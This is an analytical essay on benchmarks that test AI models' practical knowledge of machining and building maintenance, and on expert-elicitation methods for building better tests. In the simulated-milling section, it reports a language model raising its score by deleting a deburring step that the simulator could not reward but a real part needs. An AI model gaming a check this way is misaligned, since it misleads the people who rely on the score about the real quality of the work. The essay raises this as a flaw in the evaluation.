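A part can score well and still fail because of a very small area. In a plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick with a single 6 mm hole, the wall of the hole makes up about 0.8 per cent of the surface. A program that never drilled the hole would therefore score 99.2 per cent, but a customer who needed to put a bolt through the plate would reject it. A thin layer of leftover metal on a large face lowers the score a lot but may take only one more pass to remove, whereas a gouge can't be undone.

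Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a good part, because the simulation is purely geometric. *MillBill* lists clamping, tool bending, vibration and wear as the main omissions. The simulated cutter also has a shank of unlimited length, so it can reach the bottom of a hole too deep for a real one. The simulator does not cut threads, and six of the parts are longer than the travel of a typical machine.

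Most of the errors that Karvonen found would have no effect in this simulation. The part has no clamp that could cover the hole, and a thin rod never bends or chatters.

One of the language model's successes shows what can happen when a score leaves out part of the physics. For a part with a single setup, the first program gouged 7.5 per cent of the surface. The model deleted the deburring operation, and the score rose from 92.5 to 99.9 per cent. Deburring removes burrs, the small sharp slivers that cutting leaves on the edges of real metal, so in a workshop the part would still need it. A simulator that only subtracts the cutter's path never creates burrs, so a deburring pass has nothing to remove and can lower the score by nicking an edge.

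### Maintenance rules turned into questions

Machining plans fail when something gets in the way or bends. Maintenance depends more on inferring a hidden fault from a few readings. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on this, using 118 rules that engineers had written to monitor 16 types of building equipment, such as air handling units, chillers, boilers and pumps.

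Each rule consists of sensor conditions, how long they must last, and a list of things for a technician to check. One question describes a chiller that has been switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The right answer is that the oil heater, which can run while the chiller is idle, could be drawing the power.

A program turned these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. If a rule's condition is "(A or B) and C", the program makes one situation from A and C and another from B and C. It then pairs each situation with each listed cause and adds wrong options from unrelated rules. About three quarters of the questions ask for the cause that fits, and the rest ask which option does not belong. A single rule produces dozens of similar questions, so the benchmark provides much less evidence than 6,690 independent questions would.

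Many of the questions ask for the "most likely" cause, but the rules only list possible causes without ranking them. A technician with five things to check wants to know which to try first. The benchmark can't test that, because each of the five is the correct answer to a separate question.

The headline score gives each type of equipment equal weight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.7, but the differences are too small to rank the three. A simple program scored 52.7 per cent by picking the option worded most like the question. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are a lower bound on what was possible by the end of 2026.

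### How practitioners did on the same questions

De Silva and colleagues gave 40 of the questions to nine engineering practitioners from their research network, who were not allowed to look anything up. The practitioners averaged 45.0 per cent, with individual scores ranging from 25.0, the score expected from guessing, to 67.5. The 29 models averaged 56.0 per cent on the same questions. Seven models beat the best person, but with so few questions, none of their leads was statistically significant.

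This is weaker evidence of expertise in the models than it first appears. None of the nine people held the kind of fault-detection certificate that the people who wrote the rules have. Three claimed only basic familiarity with the field, and one of those three had the highest score. The four who said they worked with chillers or air handling units averaged 41.9 per cent, slightly below the average for the whole group. De Silva et al. take this to mean that the questions require specialist knowledge that ordinary work with the equipment doesn't provide. They did not test certified specialists and do not claim that the models match them.

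Another possible interpretation is that some of the questions test knowledge of how their authors thought. On 12 of the 40 questions, all nine practitioners missed the correct answer, although the authors had labelled all 12 as entry-level. If nine people guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a question about 7.5 per cent of the time, or on only about three of the 40. Something therefore drew the practitioners to other answers, perhaps a real gap in their knowledge or a correct answer as vague as "Larger AHU problem" (AHU stands for air handling unit).

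The top frontier model got ten of those 12 right. Shared vocabulary may have helped with some, since the questions that were easy for most models tended to have answers that repeated words from the conditions. But when the researchers replaced such words with placeholders throughout the benchmark, the four leading models lost only 2.1 points on average, so their answers depend on more than word associations. Their training data may have included the published guidance behind the rules, which a person who looks after chillers all day has less reason to study.

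The practitioners also had to answer written questions without most of what they use on the job. They couldn't listen to a pump, open a panel or ask what the last shift changed.

### Ten options and reversed conditions

A harder version has ten options per question instead of four. The leading score fell from 73.6 to 59.8 per cent, and only five of the 29 models got more than half the questions right. Part of the fall is because guesses are less likely to be right with more options. If Opus 4.6 could answer about 65 per cent of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest, it would score 74 per cent with four options and 68 with ten. The remaining eight or nine points came from mistaking the added wrong options for the right answer. The researchers took many of these options from similar rules. Fourteen of the 29 models scored lower than the program that only compares wording.

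In another version, the researchers reversed the comparison signs in the conditions, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original answer should no longer follow from the reversed conditions, but Opus 4.6 still chose it 63 per cent of the time and "None of the above" only 21 per cent of the time. Each of the eight models tested on this version chose "None of the above" on at most 24 per cent of the questions.

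This resembles the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne describe. De Silva et al. conclude that the models treat the rules as templates to recognise more than as conditions to evaluate.

The result may exaggerate the problem, because the old answer may still be right for some of the altered questions. With the sign reversed, the idle chiller would be drawing less than 5 kilowatts, and an oil heater could still be the reason it draws any power. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand but did not give them to the practitioners, so nobody knows how often a person would also keep the old answer. Even so, a model that evaluated the conditions carefully should have changed its answer more often than Opus 4.6 did.

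One question about a pump shows that a model can read the conditions of a rule without understanding their purpose. The pump's motor drive had stayed at its daily average output for two hours while the pressure was well away from its target. Someone who knows how the system should behave would see the steady output as the symptom, but Mistral Large, an older model, said it showed a stable load and therefore blamed the pressure sensors. An expert scored this explanation 2 out of 10 and wrote that the rule is meant to detect a drive that should be changing speed and isn't, perhaps because somebody has left it in manual mode.

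This mistake was not typical of the explanations. Five experts rated 27 of them, mostly favourably. The models were also sensitive to wording. Rewriting the symbolic conditions as ordinary sentences lowered the scores of 17 models by an average of 4.2 points. When the researchers changed the order, labels and phrasing of the ten-option questions, no model answered more than 51.5 per cent of them correctly in both the original and the altered form.

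### Slower progress than in science questions

De Silva et al. compare these results with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. The best GPQA score rose from 74.7 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 94.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best DiagnosticIQ score rose less than half as much, from 65.4 per cent for o1 to 73.6 for Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had already reached 70.6 per cent, but its successor Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8. The researchers suggest that developers train their models heavily on general science and that the gains do not carry over well to maintenance.

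They may be right, but part of the gap could come from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. A model that reasons at length can run out of room before it answers. This might explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher with ten options (32.8 per cent) than with four (30.4 per cent). The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because some of the official answers may be debatable.

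A training experiment gives more reason for caution. The researchers trained three small models only on questions about air handling units. They used written explanations for one version and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, for another. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 48.6 to 61.5 per cent with reinforcement learning, and Qwen3 rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent with explanations, almost level with the best frontier models. The models also improved on equipment that the training had not covered, where Qwen3 rose from 66.9 to 80.3 per cent.

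A small model can therefore learn much of what it needs to score well on the benchmark from one type of equipment. Some of that must be real diagnostic knowledge, since a stuck valve or a faulty sensor causes similar problems in many machines. But the same team wrote all the rules, and a model could also have learned that team's habits. The untrained Qwen3 scored 61.6 per cent in this experiment but 46.2 per cent in the main ranking. The experiment used an answer format with space for reasoning, which suggests that the main ranking underestimates at least some models.

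### What models know about sensors and failures

*FailureSensorIQ* (2025), an earlier benchmark from several of the same researchers, has 8,296 questions about ten types of industrial equipment. A typical question asks which sensor can detect a given failure in a given machine, or which failure a given sensor can detect (*Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows*, 2025). About a third of the questions have one correct answer and the rest have several.

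On questions that required an exact set of answers, the models of the time got fewer than 21 per cent completely right. Someone who judges each of five options correctly three times out of four will get all five right only 24 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score low on these questions despite a good deal of partial knowledge, although half a list of warning signs may not be enough for an engineer deciding which sensors to install.

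*FailureSensorIQ* also finds that models tended to be more accurate on machines that had more written about them in places such as Wikipedia, though the correlation is modest. This fits the idea that models lack knowledge nobody recorded, but the amount of text leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

### Are rules written by a committee tacit knowledge?

The rules in DiagnosticIQ began in 2011 as a set of 18, mostly for air handling units. Over seven years and 11 major updates, ten people expanded them to 118. A reliability engineer developed the rules and a system administrator coded them, while a committee of two to eight people met every two weeks to improve the logic. The work started from the published guidelines of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. Coding a new rule took about half an hour, but testing it and writing the advice for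 technicians took much longer.

By the definitions used here, the rules are textbook knowledge, because anyone with access to them can read and recite them. But some of this knowledge was probably relational tacit knowledge before the committee met. Its members, who each had 10 to 15 years of experience, wrote it down, which Collins says is possible with this kind of knowledge. A model that has never seen the rules must reach the same conclusions from other sources, so the benchmark can test for knowledge that these engineers gained through practice, but not for knowledge that they were unable to put into a rule.

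The rules also leave less to notice, because a question states that something is wrong and lists the relevant readings. A good technician may have to pick those readings out of hundreds, or realise that a sensor is wrong. The expert's comment on the pump is closer to tacit knowledge than the rule, which specifies that the drive's output equals its daily average but doesn't explain why that is suspicious.

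### Which of the five abilities each test reaches

| Ability | Lathe drawings | Simulated milling | Maintenance questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a rule | Indirectly, through the plan | Hardly | Yes, by matching causes to conditions |
| Recognising, unprompted, that a rule applies | Yes, for example when the bar needs support | Partly, in the choice of sides and tools | Hardly, because the question lists the abnormal readings |
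| Knowing when a rule fails | Barely | No | Only in the version with reversed conditions |
| Judging whether a plan is physically possible | Partly, as with the short bar | Only whether the cutter's path produces the right shape | No |
| Carrying it out by hand | No | No | No |

Andy's test is the broadest but also the smallest, with two drawings. The two large tests largely leave out clamping and bending, where the models Karvonen tested failed most clearly, so their higher scores do not show that newer models have overcome those failures. His repeats with the brass part suggest that they haven't. Finding out how common the failures still are would take a test with many new parts, and a machinist or a more complete simulator to check the clamping.

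## How can experienced people be brought to reveal what they know?

A better test of machining or maintenance needs questions and answers from people who do the work, and collecting them is slow. Engineers took seven years to produce DiagnosticIQ's 118 rules. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s tried the shortcut of asking experts for their rules and writing down what they said, but found that the first answers left a lot out.

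### What the builders of expert systems learned

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. It had 55 rules that no medical textbook recorded. They came from a lung physiologist who worked with "knowledge engineers", whose job was to turn an expert's knowledge into a program.

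The engineers and the physiologist worked through 100 patients' cases. As each rule emerged, they added it to the program, PUFF, and ran more cases. Some diagnoses came out wrong even though PUFF had followed the rules correctly. The gaps and contradictions sometimes surprised or frustrated the physiologist, but they showed where a rule was missing or badly stated. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with him about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers compared severity. The work took less than 50 hours of his time.

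Feigenbaum wrote of the expert that "He knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is close to Polanyi's phrase. But he thought that a second person could uncover this private knowledge by working carefully with the expert on many specific problems. Most of what PUFF's expert had left out was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because he could state it once he saw from a wrong diagnosis that it was missing.

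Builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A 1988 review, *First generation expert systems*, says that these builders often overvalued textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. It concludes that no single method of drawing out knowledge is best for every job. D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, suggested that the task may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

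Another option is to collect experts' decisions instead of asking them for rules. Michalski and Chilausky (1999, a reprint of work from 1980) compared a program that diagnosed soybean diseases using rules stated by experts with one that used rules a computer had worked out from examples. The computer's rules did better. Experts generally find it easier to judge a case than to explain their judgment, and a recent experiment with language models, described below, relies on this.

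### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, an expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task. The researcher records this, says little beyond "keep talking", and later divides the transcript into steps and classifies them. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the modern basis for the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They distinguished voicing a thought as it occurs from explaining it. Explaining takes extra thought and can change how the person does the task, so the researcher should not ask for reasons during the task.

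Thinking aloud works well for capturing what people notice without prompting. A machinist who picks up a drawing of the brass rod and mutters "that's going to whip around" has noticed how slender it is without anyone mentioning it. The transcript also shows what the machinist looked at first and which ideas he dropped.

The method works less well for the tasks at which experts are most skilled. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that familiar tasks become fast and automatic, so experts have little to say about them. Experts say more about unfamiliar tasks, but they have less expertise in them to reveal. Klein and MacGregor also warn that "why" questions can encourage people to elaborate on their reasoning in ways that have little to do with what they were thinking at the time. Rare emergencies are also hard to study this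 way, because they can't be scheduled and a firefighter can't be expected to narrate one as it happens.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding the decisions, cues and knowledge behind a job. A cognitive task analysis of replacing a pump seal lists the steps, as an ordinary task analysis does, but also records how the mechanic decided that the seal was the problem.

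Hoffman and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, sort the techniques into analysing the tasks experts usually do, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking about it. Klein and MacGregor describe one contrived task in which the expert is given a case with a piece of information missing. For example, a researcher might describe a fault to a mechanic, provide all the readings except the pump's pressure, and ask what the pressure must have been.

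Klein and MacGregor describe the process as a cycle. Interviewers first learn the basics from manuals, training materials and conversations. They choose the experts and a method, apply it, and write up the results in a usable form such as rules or a diagram. Then they look for gaps and contradictions, go back to resolve them, and revise until the account is complete and consistent.

The format used to record experts' answers can distort them. For example, a diagnostician who doesn't think in fault trees (branching diagrams of possible causes) may misrepresent what they know when asked to fill one in.

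Choosing the experts is also hard. Klein and MacGregor note that rank and years of service are unreliable guides, that the best people are often too busy, and that some of them dislike talking about their work. An employer may therefore offer a junior person who has time. A machine shop could get a better idea of who its experts are by asking its machinists who gets the jobs that others have scrapped.

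### Going back over a real incident

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s by interviewing fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan published in 1954. The interviewer asks the expert about one real event rather than about how they work in general.

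The choice of event matters most. Klein and MacGregor look for incidents in which someone with less experience might well have failed. These fall between routine work, which has become automatic, and completely new situations, in which the expert is a novice too. Klein and MacGregor also look for mistakes. They prefer events from the previous three months, although in their experience people still remember critical incidents well a year or more later.

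The interview goes over the event several times:

1. The expert tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear something up.
2. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see or hear at each point. Experts often draw a map as well.
3. The interviewer asks how the expert's understanding changed. What did they notice, what did they expect to happen next, and when did the goal change?
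4. The interviewer goes to each point where someone could have acted differently, and asks about the alternatives and why the expert did not choose them.

The probes bring out details that a general question would miss. One commander had ordered the crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. Others mentioned the colour of the smoke, which they used to judge how hot the fire was. One of the most useful questions for a test writer is how a less experienced officer might have acted differently, because the answer describes a plausible mistake. Interviews with paramedics produced a list of the signs they used to recognise heart attack victims, including some that appeared before the standard symptoms.

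The commanders also rarely reported comparing options. One who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass considered each piece of equipment on its own. He realised that the usual harness wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, and then settled on a ladder belt after imagining the rescue. If an interviewer had asked him to list his options and weigh their advantages, he might have given a tidy answer describing a comparison he never made.

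The method depends on memory, and people remember vivid events better than typical ones. Klein and MacGregor concede that cues are hard to recover when a decision came from instant recognition, and that their analysis of decision points relied largely on inference. They report that the experts were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. That is encouraging, but an expert can also approve a neat explanation of something he did for another reason.

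### From "I would support it" to a statement that someone can test

This interview is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. An interviewer asks a machinist how to turn a brass pin 6 mm in diameter that sticks 60 mm out of the collet. He answers, "I would support it." The advice is sound, but he doesn't say when it applies.

The interviewer asks for a real job where this mattered. The machinist remembers a batch of twenty such pins. He turned the first without support, and it came out 0.06 mm thicker at the free end than near the collet, although the drawing allowed a difference of only 0.02 mm. The interviewer asks how he knew the cause. He says the surface was smooth, so the bar was bending away from the tool, not chattering. He put a live centre in the free end, and the second pin was fine.

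The interviewer asks what else he could have done. He says he could have started with a much thicker bar and cut it to size in one pass, but the shop had only 8 mm bar that day. Asked about a pin half as long, he says he wouldn't have supported it, because he usually starts using support at about five diameters, or 30 mm for this pin. He says a centre would be the wrong choice if the end were too small for a centre hole or the customer didn't want a hole there. Asked what an apprentice would get wrong, he says the apprentice would press the centre in too hard and bow the pin.

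The interviewer can now write:

*If a 6 mm brass pin sticks out of the collet by more than 30 mm and its diameter may vary by no more than 0.02 mm, support the free end with a live centre, pressed in lightly. If the end can't take a centre hole, start with a much thicker bar and cut it to size in one pass.*

This version is useful because it can be proved wrong. Under the same force, bending grows with the cube of the length, so the unsupported pin should come out only about 0.0075 mm too thick at 30 mm. It should reach the 0.02 mm limit at about 42 mm, or seven diameters. The machinist's limit of five diameters is therefore stricter than steady bending requires. He may have seen chatter start earlier, he may be allowing for a tool that gets dull during the batch, or it may just be habit. The interviewer should ask him why, and then someone should turn a few unsupported pins of each length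 and measure them. If the measurements support the statement, it can be used as a test question.

### Scoring judgements against experts' judgements

In *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* (1985), the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg asked people to rate possible responses to realistic work situations, rather than to explain anything. The situations were mostly for business managers and academic psychologists, and people rated how good or important each response was on a seven-point scale. A situation might concern a new manager who wants to advance quickly, and the responses might include finding a mentor or volunteering for a visible project.

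Later versions scored people by how far their ratings were from the average ratings of a group of experts. A typical score is

D = Σ (rᵢ − mᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the person's rating of response i and mᵢ is the experts' average. A low score is good. Suppose that the experts' averages for three responses are 6, 2 and 5. Someone who answers 5, 3 and 5 gets a score of 2, while someone who answers 4 every time gets 9.

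The score measures agreement with experts, so it measures correctness only if the experts are right. It also works badly when they disagree. If half the machinists on a panel rate a tailstock 7 for a thin brass rod and the other half rate it 1, the average is 4, and the best score goes to someone who answers 4, although none of the machinists believes that.

Wagner and Sternberg found that people with more experience in a field tended to score better on their tests, and that scores were related to signs of career success such as salary. But the scores were only weakly related to performance on a conventional test of verbal reasoning. They concluded that their tests measured practical intelligence, which ordinary intelligence tests largely miss.

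Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who studied how employers select workers, disputed this in 1993. In their view, what Wagner and Sternberg called tacit knowledge was a narrow kind of job knowledge. They argued that people with higher general intelligence learn a job faster and that this knowledge helps them do it well, so explaining the results does not require a second kind of intelligence. Linda Gottfredson argued at greater length in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003) that the evidence came from a few studies, most of them small, and could not support such broad claims. Sternberg defended his research in a reply.

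Part of the dispute is about who took the tests. Managers and students at selective universities have already been selected for ability, so their intelligence scores vary less than the whole population's. If two measures correlate at 0.5 in the population, and a study's participants have only half the usual spread on one of them, the correlation falls to about 0.28. About half of studies with 50 people would fail to detect a correlation that small. A weak relationship in such a group is therefore poor evidence that the two abilities are separate.

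A test for language models doesn't need to settle whether practical intelligence exists, but Schmidt and Hunter's objection still applies in another form, because a model might do well on such questions by using ordinary job knowledge from manuals. To show that the questions measure more than this, a researcher would also have to give the model a textbook test on the same trade and check whether the new score predicts how well the model's plans turn out better than the textbook score does. Wagner and Sternberg's situations also came mainly from office and academic life, where most of what matters can be described in a paragraph.

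### Guidance inferred from what experts do

All of these methods require the expert to take part. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out experts' knowledge by reading examples of what they did.

Their material was online mathematics tutoring for children in grades one to five. Earlier researchers had collected 700 short exchanges, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and had asked experienced teachers how they would have replied instead. These researchers had also carried out a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors, which produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

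Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these exchanges, with both replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One version allowed any number of steps, and another required three, like the experts' framework. In a third version, GPT-4o had no exchanges to read and relied on what it had learned in training. The other two conditions were the experts' own framework and no guidance.

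In the first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes under each condition. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies. The researchers recruited 100 people for each condition and excluded those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions, which left 456. Each participant saw three worked examples and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. It also rated its own replies for how human they sounded.

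| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Experts' stated framework | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Inferred without exchanges | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Inferred from exchanges, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Inferred from exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The guidance in the last row did best in both studies. It beat the experts' framework by 0.25 points when the model wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices with this guidance scored slightly higher on average than the experts, but the margin of error was about 0.7 points either way, so the study does not show that the novices had caught up.

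### What the novices gained

Most of the improvement was in tone. Compared with novices who had the experts' framework, those with the best inferred guidance scored 0.82 points higher for caring but not significantly higher for usefulness. The model's own replies also showed a clear gain in caring and a smaller, uncertain one in usefulness. The inferred guidance was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. Novices given this guidance opened about 60 per cent of their replies with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent for those given the guidance inferred without exchanges.

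Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi, because the experts had apparently failed to say something that their behaviour revealed. A simpler possibility is that format accounts for much of the difference between the experts' framework and the inferred guidance. The framework does mention encouraging and motivating the pupil, but only as items in long lists of strategies and intentions. It reads like a scheme for classifying replies and gives a beginner little help in choosing one, whereas the inferred guidance consists of instructions that a beginner can follow immediately. When the model had to compress its guidance into three steps, it helped novices no more than the experts' framework did. A fairer comparison would have asked the four experts to write instructions for a beginner.

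Ordinary published advice also did surprisingly well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general tips from two university teaching centres on correcting students, its replies scored about as well overall as with the best inferred guidance. The inferred guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points over one set of tips and 0.60 over the other, but lower than the first set on caring. When they repeated the test and let the model search 420 exchanges, the inferred guidance beat both sets overall. The exchanges therefore seem to have added something specific to teaching mathematics, but the advice to be encouraging was already on the web.

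GPT-4o inferred the guidance, wrote the replies in the first study and rated the replies in both, so it may have favoured its own idea of good tutoring. To check this, the researchers also had xAI's Grok 4 Fast rate replies, and its ratings were similar. Two newer Claude models produced largely the same results when they did every step of the first study, but with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' framework beat the inferred guidance. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies between them. GPT-4o's ranking agreed well with theirs for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54), which matters more to a pupil who can't do the sum. The researchers didn't measure whether pupils learned more.

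### From a tutor's replies to a machinist's setup

An online tutor works almost entirely in text, so a transcript gives the model nearly everything the tutor did. A machinist's programs and setup sheets would show the order of operations, the tools and the speeds, but not the sound that made him stop the machine, how tightly he closed the vise, or the setup he considered and rejected. A model could infer from many jobs that he supports long pins, but it could not easily infer the reason, which is that one pin came out tapered and was scrapped before anyone recorded it. A critical decision interview is a good way to recover such details.

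Cho and colleagues could also compare each expert reply with a novice's reply to the same mistake. Shops rarely have two people plan the same part, so someone would have to arrange such a comparison. After a few minutes' reading, novices could start a reply with "Good try", but a beginner who reads "press the centre in lightly" still has to learn how lightly to press. Scoring the results would be easier in a workshop, where someone can check with a micrometer whether the pin is within 0.02 mm instead of having a model rate the work.

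## How should a test of practical knowledge be built and scored?

A good interview ends with a rule, such as the machinist's rule that the free end of the brass pin needs support if more than 30 mm sticks out, unless the end can't take a centre hole. The test writer needs several questions for each rule, because a model can recite the rule and still write a plan that ignores it. The marking also needs to allow for more than one good plan.

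*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 existing benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Only about half of the benchmark papers discussed construct validity, and nearly all had at least one weakness.

### Three questions for each rule

For the pin, the questions could be:

1. State the rule. "When does a bar on a lathe need support at its free end, and what do machinists use?"
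2. Use it. "Plan how to turn twenty brass pins, 6 mm in diameter and 60 mm long. The diameter may vary by no more than 0.02 mm along the pin." A list of the shop's tools and bars comes with the question, and a live centre is one item among thirty. Nothing in it mentions bending or support.
3. Handle an exception. The task is the same, but a note on the drawing forbids a centre hole in either end.

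The exception question should differ from the use question as little as possible, so that the altered fact is the only reason to change the answer. For some rules, it is worth testing two exceptions. In this example the machinist can't use the usual remedy, and a second question could make the pin 15 mm long so that he wouldn't need it.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) similarly tested whether models could define a concept separately from whether they could use it. They asked seven models, all now old, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models still got about 28 per cent of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, and they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

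Mancoridis et al. argue that exams work for people because those who can define a concept can normally use it, but that this isn't true of models. Ryle's example of the chess player suggests that it isn't always true of people either, so practitioners should answer all three questions too.

### Why the exception needs its own question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the right answer is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car is needed, or because it tends to answer "drive" to questions of this kind. Asking whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card distinguishes these explanations, because that errand doesn't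 require the car.

They built 100 such pairs about everyday situations. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem of carrying something heavy. Five people judged each version, and a pair was kept only if at least four of them agreed on what to do. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed this and the other checks. The researchers fixed each batch of questions before showing it to any model.

Their score, selectivity, is

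S = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is how often the model acts on the hidden constraint when it applies, and p₀ is how often it does so when it doesn't. A model that always drives gets 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Acts on the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
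| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models by the ordinary score but fourth by selectivity. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance because the ratings behind them were also used to select the pairs.

The models did often miss one type of constraint, that an object has to be in a certain place. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they answered that one should drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. The plan that involved drilling a hole through the collet block has the same fault.

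### What a gap between the scores proves

Suppose, as an invented example, a test covers 20 rules and a model states 19 of them correctly, uses 11 and handles 6 of the exceptions. The model failed to use eight or nine of the rules it could state, depending on whether it used the one it couldn't state. If stating and using rules were equally hard, a difference this lopsided would come up by chance about 2 per cent of the time at most, so the gap between them is probably real.

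The drop from 11 to 6 is weaker evidence. At best, the six exceptions all belong to rules that the model used, which leaves five rules that count towards a drop and none against it. Even then, all five would point the same way by chance about 6 per cent of the time, as with five coin tosses.

The totals also don't show how many rules the model both used and set aside correctly. It could be six or none. If it is none, the model might just be adding a centre to some parts and leaving it off others, regardless of the drawing. The number of rules with both answers right should therefore appear beside the three totals.

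A real gap between stating a rule and using it may have causes other than weak practical knowledge. A question that tests use is longer than a request to state the rule, and it may require arithmetic. In DiagnosticIQ, the benchmark of maintenance rules, De Silva and colleagues found that each extra mathematical or comparison operation in a question cut the odds of a correct answer from Opus 4.6 by about 47 per cent. A model that fails such a question may understand the equipment but get the arithmetic wrong. Giving it a calculator mostly rules out that explanation.

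Asking the use question again with a hint helps to show why the model failed. If it uses 18 rules instead of 11 after a reminder to check for things like bending, it had trouble recognising when the extra rules applied. If it still uses 11, it can't apply the rest even when told to.

Models can fail in this second way on very simple tasks. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether every number in a list was positive. They also told it to read from left to right and answer "false" at the first counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer.

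The gap also doesn't show that the missing knowledge is tacit, since the model may lack information that is written in a handbook. If working machinists use only 12 of the 20 rules under the same conditions, a score of 11 is good.

### Choosing the form of the answer

| Format | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model can pick a good answer from a list | Whether it would have thought of the answer | Writing plausible wrong options |
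| Free plan with pass/fail checks | Missing steps, wrong order, wrong dimensions | Sound plans and faults that nobody foresaw | Writing 30 to 50 checks per part |
| Expert grading | Unusual plans, bad reasons for good steps | Errors the expert overlooks too | Hours of skilled time for every new model |
| Simulation | Whether the modelled process gives the right shape | Any physics the program leaves out | Building the simulator, then very little |
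| Making the object | Nearly everything that affects the result | Faults that happen not to matter that day | Machine time, metal, a machinist and some risk |

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options remind the model of possible answers, and the score depends heavily on how the test writer chose them. Mistral Large had the same knowledge of the equipment throughout DiagnosticIQ, yet its score fell in the ten-option version. It dropped from 63.9 to 28.9 per cent when the model had to pick the right cause, but only from 71.0 to 62.6 per cent when it had to pick the option that did not belong.

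A language model can do some of the grading. For exception questions, where the hidden constraint doesn't apply, it should be given only the question, the correct answer and the response. When Li and colleagues also gave a grader based on GPT-5.4 the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to these questions wrong. Without the constraint, it made no mistakes.

Making the part is the best check of a machining plan, but a skilled machinist tends to fix a bad plan without thinking about it. For a fair test, the machinist has to follow the plan literally and record every point where they would have done something different. They must also be free to stop before a crash.

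A test writer can combine the formats by marking every plan against checks, simulating the tool's path, and machining parts from a random sample of the plans. If 5 of 50 plans that passed the checks produce scrap, about a tenth of the passes are wrong, and the scrapped parts show which checks are missing.

### One fatal error

Suppose one plan passes 39 of 40 checks but leaves the clamp over the place where the hole should go. Another passes 36, and its four faults only make the job slower. The first plan scores 97.5 per cent and the second 90, but only the second produces a part.

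The test writer should therefore decide in advance which faults are fatal and give zero to any plan that contains one. Minor faults can lower the scores of the other plans. Crashing the machine should count for more than scrapping a pin, so the report should list errors that would crash the machine separately.

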